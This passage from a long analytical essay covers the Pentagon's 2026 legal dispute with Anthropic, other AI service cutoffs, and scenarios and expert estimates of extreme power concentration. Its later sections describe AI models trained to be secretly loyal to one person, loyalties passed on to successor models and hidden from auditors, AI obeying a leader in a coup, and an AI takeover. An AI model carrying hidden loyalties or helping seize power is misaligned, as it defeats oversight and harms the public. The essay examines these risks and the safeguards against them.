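She also found that Anthropic did not fall under the 2010 law Hegseth had used, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. She thought Congress meant the law for covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly disagreed about a contract. The Pentagon had not shown that it considered less drastic measures, as the law required. Its regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was still negotiating with the company.

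The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin sided with the government on one point, rejecting the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

### Why the Pentagon won in Washington

Anthropic had to contest the other designation in a different court because, under the 2018 law behind it, challenges go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. That court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

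The 2018 law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and the restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. The argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

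Anthropic answered that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in models it has delivered. The majority did not think this settled the matter, because Anthropic reshapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

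| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the designation under the 2010 law | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it take a hostile act? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
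| Failure to give advance notice | Unlawful | No ground for overturning the decision |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The exclusion stands |

The courts ruled differently largely because the laws are worded differently, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. One likely reason is that Lin was also judging the president's order and the ban on all commercial dealings, which were much harder to explain as a dispute over a contract term.

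Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" in the law and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats.

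On 13 October Anthropic asked all of the Washington court's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have supported the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

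### What each side could not see

In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic could disable it during a battle. The evidence did not support the second claim. Anthropic cannot see into or alter a model it has delivered, as it had told the Washington court, and the government did not dispute this in California. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions.

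The worry about new versions is more serious. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version on prompts that resemble real tasks before using it, and the government offered Lin no evidence that these tests were inadequate. But tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a new version refused one military request in 10,000, testers who tried 5,000 typical requests would have about a 61% chance of seeing no refusals. The auditing experiments suggest that a deliberately hidden refusal could be even harder to find.

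However, this concern applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed from other suppliers in whether the Pentagon trusted it. When the Pentagon switched to OpenAI, it replaced one model it could not fully inspect with another, from a company that had accepted its terms.

Anthropic also could not fully see how Claude Gov was used. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The company's ban on mass surveillance therefore depended on a promise from the customer. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that promise and might never have learned that someone had broken it. The promise could still matter, because it would give an official or a contractor's employee written grounds to object.

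Each side had an information advantage. Anthropic knew more about how Claude fails, and the Pentagon knew what it was using Claude for. In the theory of biased advice, a seller's warnings about its own product are more credible than its praise, because warnings usually reduce its sales. That supports Amodei's claim that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons. Michael suspected other motives, and wrote that Anthropic was using the negotiations for its own public relations.

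### Who needed whom

The Pentagon plainly wanted to keep Claude. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it, and Michael was still exchanging drafts after the company had supposedly become an unacceptable danger. Security clearance and retraining would slow any replacement.

But the Pentagon did not need Claude enough to accept the two limits. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. As Emerson's rule predicts, these alternatives reduced Anthropic's power. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms but could not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's terms. It did not try to exploit the military's dependence by threatening a sudden exit, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

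The state's leverage was far greater, and most of it came from outside the contract. The contract was worth at most 100 million dollars a year to Anthropic. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least 20 times as much. A supplier willing to lose 500 million dollars to keep a limit on surveillance would hold out if refusing cost it only a contract of this size, but would give in if it cost two billion.

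Anthropic held out, helped by good lawyers it could afford and fast-growing revenue. The government argued that the company's growth in the spring showed it had suffered no real stigma, but Lin replied that she had already suspended the measures by then. Before the suspension, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about what the orders meant for them. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to defence.

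Customers may also avoid a company more than the law requires. After the Washington ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling covers only the Pentagon's supply chain, but a cautious contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that its military work doesn't involve Claude at all.

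### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier should not decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander cannot plan a mission around a tool whose maker may object to it. Michael said that at a December meeting Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if officials called the company in real time to ask for them. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations. Even so, having to call for an exception could be unworkable during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

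Anthropic can reply that it never claimed a right to the contract. It declined to sell its product for two purposes and offered to leave. Limiting the government to "lawful" uses is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, some of the practices he fears may already be legal. In classified work, the government mostly decides what the law allows, and people who never learn it is watching them can hardly sue.

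The two positions conflict less than they appeared to in public. It is reasonable for the Pentagon to insist on a supplier that accepts its terms and for Anthropic to refuse to be that supplier. The punishment is much harder to defend, especially the ban on unrelated business, for which the government could find no legal basis.

Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If every capable supplier gives in, no AI company will be able to refuse the state a use of its models, much as if no officer could refuse an order. Leaving the limits to a few chief executives would be a poor alternative, because they could set limits that serve themselves. A law passed by Congress would bind every supplier and president until Congress changed it, and many more people would have had a say in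 it.

### The prosecutor's email and the coding company

In the Pentagon case, the customer ended the relationship, but two disputes from 2025 show what can happen when a customer loses a service it wants to keep.

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Many European officials took this as proof that Washington could cut off the digital services their offices depend on.

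Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two versions are compatible if the official lost his account while the court kept its service, but Microsoft's wording does not make clear who disconnected him. Either way, the pressure came from a government that was not a party to the contract. This resembles Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect, with a software company as the hub. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative. The case involved email rather than AI, but the same company often supplies both.

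Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time for about $3 billion, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

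A company has no general duty to supply its main rival, and Kaplan's explanation is believable. But Windsurf's users had no part in the sale, and many wanted Claude in particular. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, restricted access for some users and promoted Google's Gemini model at a discount. The sale to OpenAI then collapsed. After Google hired Mohan, another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf in July, and the tool regained access to Claude.

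| | Who ended the service | Notice | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | The customer | 180 days to remove the products, set by the customer | OpenAI and other suppliers |
| Criminal Court and Microsoft | Unclear; Microsoft denies cutting off the court | Unclear | A Swiss email provider for Khan; later openDesk for the court |
| Windsurf and Anthropic | The supplier | Less than five days, according to Windsurf | Other hosts of Claude; Google's Gemini |

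The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's services, while Windsurf had less than a week's notice. Anthropic was weaker than the Pentagon but stronger than Windsurf, which fits Emerson's view of power. Windsurf could still use rival models and other hosts, but the interruption hurt it because customers can leave a coding tool within days if it stops working well.

### What single cases can establish

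One case is enough to prove that something can happen, and these cases show that a government can use its purchasing power to threaten an AI company's other business, and that an AI company can withdraw a model at short notice because of who is acquiring its customer. Cases can also rule out explanations. For example, if Claude had had a kill switch, the Pentagon would have had every reason to present evidence of it to the court.

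Like the Grok incidents, these cases are a poor guide to how often such things happen. A supplier that dropped its limits after seeing how Anthropic was treated would leave no court record, and neither would a customer that accepted a price rise because it could not leave. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, but nobody can count the decisions this fear has changed. Some companies may accept "any lawful use" because they agree with it.

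Court findings are also limited as evidence because they can rest on untested claims. When Lin called a fact undisputed, she meant that the other side had not contested it. Much of the record on Anthropic's access to its models comes from the company's own executives. Their account is credible because the Pentagon was well placed to contradict it and did not. But no independent expert inspected the classified systems for the court, so outsiders still have to rely on the two parties for information about how the military uses Claude.

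## Scenarios and expert estimates of extreme power concentration

In each of these disputes, someone was able to push back against the controller. X users exposed Grok's strange replies, Anthropic took the Pentagon to court, and Windsurf bought access to Claude from other hosts. Writers on extreme power concentration describe how a controller might reach a point where nobody can push back. This has never happened, so they rely on scenarios and guesses, some of which are careful.

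### A coup that needs few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in an April 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, consider AI systems that outdo the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to use such systems for a coup. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, although Hadshar notes elsewhere that mature democracies almost never have coups.

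Coups are hard partly because soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that obey a single leader could do their work instead. A president might press for military AI that puts presidential orders above the law, and in an arms race the military might deploy it before anyone had tested it properly. The new ruler could later replace even the supporters who helped with the coup.

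Extreme power concentration could start in the civil service, without robot soldiers. AI systems loyal to an elected leader could handle surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents until the leader had removed most of the checks on the office.

Secret loyalties in AI models would let someone prepare a coup without the state's knowledge. They are especially dangerous if one model can pass its loyalty on to the next. A chief executive who had replaced most of the company's researchers with AI could tell the AI to make the next model secretly loyal too, and that model would do the same to its successor. The army might eventually buy one of the later models. An auditor would therefore have to find out which earlier models, as well as which people, had helped build the model under test.

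A few people might also get exclusive access to the most capable AI. This could happen because development becomes too expensive for most companies, because a government merges the leading projects, or because one project automates its research and pulls ahead. That project's leader could then cite security to keep the best model from nearly everyone. With that model, a small group could design weapons without engineers who might talk to a journalist, or take control of military machines that others had deployed. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. The model could also help the group take power more slowly, for example by searching a constitution for weak points.

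Exclusive access to the best model makes the other dangers worse. A head of state could ask it which parts of the army to automate first. A chief executive could use it to hide an AI system's loyalty to them so well that auditors with weaker models would miss it. Either leader would then know things nobody else did, run systems nobody else could inspect, and supply the forces everyone else relied on for protection.

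Forethought illustrates this with a short story. In the story, the US government merges advanced AI development into one project under Dr Nathan Reeves in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Worried that the Pentagon will misuse his work, he then ensures that every later system is secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this because they have no comparable AI. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House.

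The story is most useful as a list of things that have to go wrong together: one project, one person with broad authority over it, no tester with an equally good model, and an army that gets all its AI from the same supplier. If a second supplier had provided half of the robots, Reeves would have faced robots he did not control.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought proposes audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what models can do, monitoring of AI systems, and security against insiders who tamper with training. Most of these measures would also help against misaligned AI, because a model with a hidden loyalty to a person behaves much like one with a hidden aim of its own.

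Security also has to cover outsiders. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, one reader points out that limiting control of the best AI to a few trusted people does not stop a hacker from impersonating one of them. Another suggestion is that developers avoid keeping "helpful-only" models, which they train to follow any instruction and use internally, because such a model would be very useful to a plotter. They could instead make temporary versions for particular tests and delete the weights afterwards.

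The obvious weakness of these safeguards is that the person most likely to attempt a coup may be in charge of them. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but argues that no leader could remove all of them alone, citing government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. It also argues that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so a safeguard can work by preventing that opportunity.

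That last point seems right, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since made terms of service look like a weak safeguard against a government. Anthropic could not see how the military used its model, and the Pentagon replaced the company when it would not drop its limits. A supplier's terms restrain a government only as long as the government wants to keep that supplier. If a legislature imposed the limits instead, the executive would find it harder to escape them by switching suppliers.

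### Losing sight of what is happening

A small group could also come to rule without anything that looks like a coup. Hadshar uses the term "epistemic interference" for the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. Some of this erosion could be unplanned, if AI progress becomes too fast to follow or competition fills the news with unreliable information. People seeking power could also deliberately hide what they are doing.

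Hadshar treats this as one of three routes to extreme concentration, alongside power grabs and economic forces that make a few people enormously rich. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which matters most, but the three can reinforce each other. Someone who seizes a government gains control over information and wealth, wealth buys political influence, and people who don't know what is happening can't stop it.

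In Hadshar's main scenario, a fictional US company called Apex AI builds AI in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists. The government fears China and puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. Apex plans to merge with a rival, which would give the merged company 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the council's models forecast economic collapse if it fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear that it serves the national interest. Most of those assistants are older models from the two merging companies. By 2035 the executives could take over the council openly but have no need to.

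On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar described a scenario in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the most handouts wins. People tolerate this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

Apex supplies hospital software nationwide. It knows what the council is considering, nobody can detect the slant in its models, and the state can't function without it. There is also no single day when people would know to protest.

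The experiments on persuasion count somewhat against this scenario, since eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed people's views on basic income. But Apex mostly has to influence nine council members who ask its models for forecasts, and nobody has run a good experiment on people in that position. Epistemic interference also doesn't require changing anyone's mind, because it can keep people who already agree from organising. The Chinese models that refuse to help with petitions are probably the closest example researchers have observed.

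The scenario depends heavily on citizens having so few sources of advice. If they could put the same question to an independent company's model, or run an open-weight one, some would get a different account of the merger, though they would still have to decide which account to believe.

### One company far ahead

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that developers already need AI to find and repair software flaws as fast as other AI can discover them. Societies may come to need AI in the same way to protect them from fraud, propaganda and drone attacks carried out with AI. Cotra worries about what happens if only one company has the best models. Depending on AI for protection is risky even when several companies have equally good models, but much riskier when they don't.

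In June 2026 Cotra estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of each other. That gap is small at ordinary rates of progress, but it could become large if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Suppose the closest rival is three months behind. If the amount of useful work the best AI can do doubles every six months, the leader's AI can do about 1.4 times as much as the rival's. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader's AI can do about 90 times as much.

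The police and the army might then have to rely entirely on the leading company's AI, even for protection against that same AI. If the company had trained it to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. In Emerson's terms, the state would have almost no alternatives left, and so would lose most of its ability to refuse the company's demands.

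How much the company could do with its lead is less certain. Unless something stopped it, the rival would reach the same level three months later, so the leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one before then. Breaking into a rival's computers might take days, but building a weapons factory would normally take far longer, and many people would notice the construction. The argument is therefore more convincing for power that can be gained with computers alone than for power that requires physical construction, though very capable AI might shorten the building time too.

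Cotra proposes two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to prevent anyone from secretly training them to do otherwise. An outside body would check compliance with both rules. The rule on sales would have caused a problem in April 2026, when Anthropic had good reasons not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. Exempting dangerous models would be sensible, but those models are also the most useful for seizing power. The rule on obeying the law seems better, although it protects people less against a government that can change the law.

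One reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, with the executive branch controlling which models are released and what aims they have. This would replace the danger from an unaccountable company with a similar one from the president's office.

### Forethought's 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026; LessWrong version, cited by the author's username) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Heads of government account for most of this. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve a company leader alone come to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. In its newsletter in November 2026, Forethought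 reached a similar view of who is most dangerous.

These figures assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI does what its controllers intend. Someone who doubts either assumption should expect a lower overall risk from these routes. For example, a reader who gives superintelligence an 80% chance and alignment a 50% chance would get 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%. That excludes the chance of rule by a few without superintelligence, which nonplus did not estimate.

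The ranges around the estimates are wide. They combine intuition about the totals with a simple model, whose inputs are also intuitive guesses about smaller questions. Splitting a problem up like this makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't supply the missing facts. Few people can tell a 40% hunch from a 50% one, yet small differences like this grow when a model multiplies them. If a route needs three things to happen, and each has a 40% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole route has a chance of about 6%. At 50% each, it has a chance of 12.5%.

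The ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the total. If nonplus overestimated every route by a factor of three, the total would fall to about 8%, but heads of government would still account for most of it. The Pentagon case gives the ranking some support from outside the model, because it showed that the US government could do much more damage to an AI company than the company could do in return.

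### The survey of 272 experts

In late 2025, a much larger group, 272 experts, assessed 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, by spreading probability over five levels of harm for the five years to late 2030.

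On average, the experts gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, and an 11% chance if they took "pragmatic" measures. Among the five risks with the highest average severity, only dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21%) scored higher without new measures. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

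The full name of this item was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its description covered concentrated power and resources that lead to greater inequality. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars or did comparable damage to things like democracy. So an expert who expected a few companies to overcharge the world by just over 100 billion dollars, roughly a thousandth of its annual output, could give the same answer as one who expected a permanent dictatorship. The survey can't show how many experts expected each outcome. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of catastrophe may not be equally bad, and suggest that "authoritarian lock-in" might belong in the same category as more than 100 million deaths.

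The effect of mitigation is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic measures short to avoid steering the experts with a particular budget. Some experts may have imagined a few new reporting rules, and others a serious regulator.

| Source | Chance | What it counts | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | 23% | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century; alignment solved |
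| nonplus | 8% | The same outcome, by routes involving only a company leader | Superintelligence this century; alignment solved |
| Saeri and colleagues | 18% | Catastrophic harm from concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits by 2030 | No new measures against AI risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | 11% | The same harm by 2030 | Pragmatic measures |

The 23% and the 18% are estimates of different things. The experts were looking only five years ahead, and most of what they were asked to imagine falls well short of 25 people controlling the future.

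These estimates also have no track record to check them against. A weather forecaster's 20% predictions can be tested over hundreds of days by counting whether it rained on about a fifth of them, but there is no comparable series of AI-enabled takeovers. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The range around their 18% average, 12.1 to 24.8%, reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. It would stay narrow even if all the experts shared the same mistake. People who choose to study AI risks may also be more worried than others who know just as much.

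The estimates are still somewhat useful because they show that quite a few informed people take the possibility seriously, and they reveal assumptions that critics can challenge one at a time. They are much too weak to use for calculating precisely how much to spend on prevention. But even someone who thinks they are five times too high should probably want the cheaper safeguards, such as checking a model for hidden loyalties before giving it control of weapons.

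The surveyed experts also said that AI developers and governments bear the most responsibility for dealing with nearly all the risks, and that users and the public are the most vulnerable. That arrangement is normal for most risks, as it is in aviation, but for power concentration it means that the people responsible for prevention are those Forethought considers most likely to seize power.

### Could a government stop a company?

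A government has courts, soldiers and the ability to cut off a data centre's electricity. It can also do a company enormous financial damage, as Anthropic's experience shows. These are good reasons to think a company is unlikely to take over on its own, at least while companies depend on a state for land, electricity and legal protection.

But a government can act only on what it knows, and in autumn 2026 the US government was still arranging to get the information it needed. On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a commitment they called "morally binding". According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Days before the signing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites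 of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator in mid-2026.

The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, which works with six leading developers. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that at its first meeting in October, the force commissioned a study of AI risks and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, to set up a system for reporting incidents. Such a system would make it harder for a company to hide what it is doing, provided it reports honestly. The industry may also get a new self-regulatory organisation, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

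Closer ties between the White House and AI developers could help the government stop a dangerous company. An alliance between a head of government and a company would also need such ties, although nothing suggests that anyone created them for that purpose. Stead and Hobbs call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a "warning shot" for risks of this kind. State power is therefore a good objection to the idea that a company could take over by itself, but not to extreme concentration in general, because a president who can make every AI company obey may also be a danger.

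### Would rivals and wider access keep power spread out?

Competition has held up so far. In May 2026, the best models from four companies scored too closely on Epoch AI's index to be clearly separated, and open-weight models were a few months behind. Hadshar accepts that this may continue. AI research might never speed up enough to give one company a large lead, or the speed-up might end quickly and let the others catch up. If performance comes to depend less on a model's initial training and more on the computing power used while it runs, more companies might be able to compete.

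A company's private lead could be larger, though, and rivalry can also end without anyone winning the technical race. In Hadshar's scenario, the government merges the companies' work because it fears a foreign competitor. In Forethought's story, it puts one person in charge of everything for the sake of national security. Governments find both arguments hard to resist.

AI might also spread power by giving ordinary people expertise they could not otherwise afford. A small union could have a thousand-page contract analysed overnight, and a local newspaper could check every payment a council had made. Hadshar adds that AI could make governments more transparent, and could combine millions of people's preferences well enough to make more direct democracy practical. This is a serious possibility, and people are already using AI to investigate the companies that make it.

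Better advice doesn't necessarily give people more power, though. A citizen with an excellent AI lawyer still needs a court whose judgments the government obeys. AI that lets ten people do the work of thousands helps a campaign group, but it helps a would-be dictator more, because the dictator has had to rely on thousands of people who might refuse. Large projects have depended on this kind of cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its leaders needed every group of them to cooperate. Those with the best models and the most computers will also get the most work done.

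### Can prevention make things worse?

Someone who fears a coup may decide it is safest to put their own allies in charge of AI. One commenter on Forethought's post calls this the cynical version of prevention, and adds that leaders who believe in the danger might race even faster to be first. Another compares it to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union installed dictators whose loyalty was always doubtful. Such alliances often break, and only one small group can end up in control, so nearly everyone who tries this should expect to lose.

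Forethought argues that even very powerful people should therefore support limits on everyone, themselves included. Hadshar agrees, but warns that badly executed plans could backfire. A safeguard is more likely to do so if it gives more people the power to issue orders than if it gives more people the power to refuse them. An AI regulator with the sole right to approve models would be a tempting target for capture. If an inspector, a court and a legislative committee can each see how the government instructs its military AI, a plotter has to get past all three.

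Keeping several companies equally capable would make it harder for one to dominate, but Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. A commenter on Forethought's post goes further and suggests that a human coup might be the lesser evil if it prevented an AI takeover. The comment supposes that rule by one person would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover were 20%, preventing it would save almost 20% of that value on average, more than the 10% lost to the coup.

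The calculation assumes that the coup would prevent the AI takeover. A reply in the same discussion gives a good reason to doubt this. Because most people would oppose the plotters, they would have to trust their AI with a great deal of power and could ask few humans to watch it. If the AI had aims of its own, this would be an ideal opportunity to pursue them. If it handed power to the plotters as instructed, alignment had probably been going well, so the coup had prevented little. Forethought also argues that human rule is not clearly the milder outcome, since one person's permanent control of the world could be as bad as an AI's or worse.

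The conflict is smallest for audits, because an investigator searching a model for hidden aims doesn't need to know in advance whether a person planted them or training produced them by accident. Deliberately keeping the race close is much harder to defend, because it reduces one of these dangers while increasing the other.
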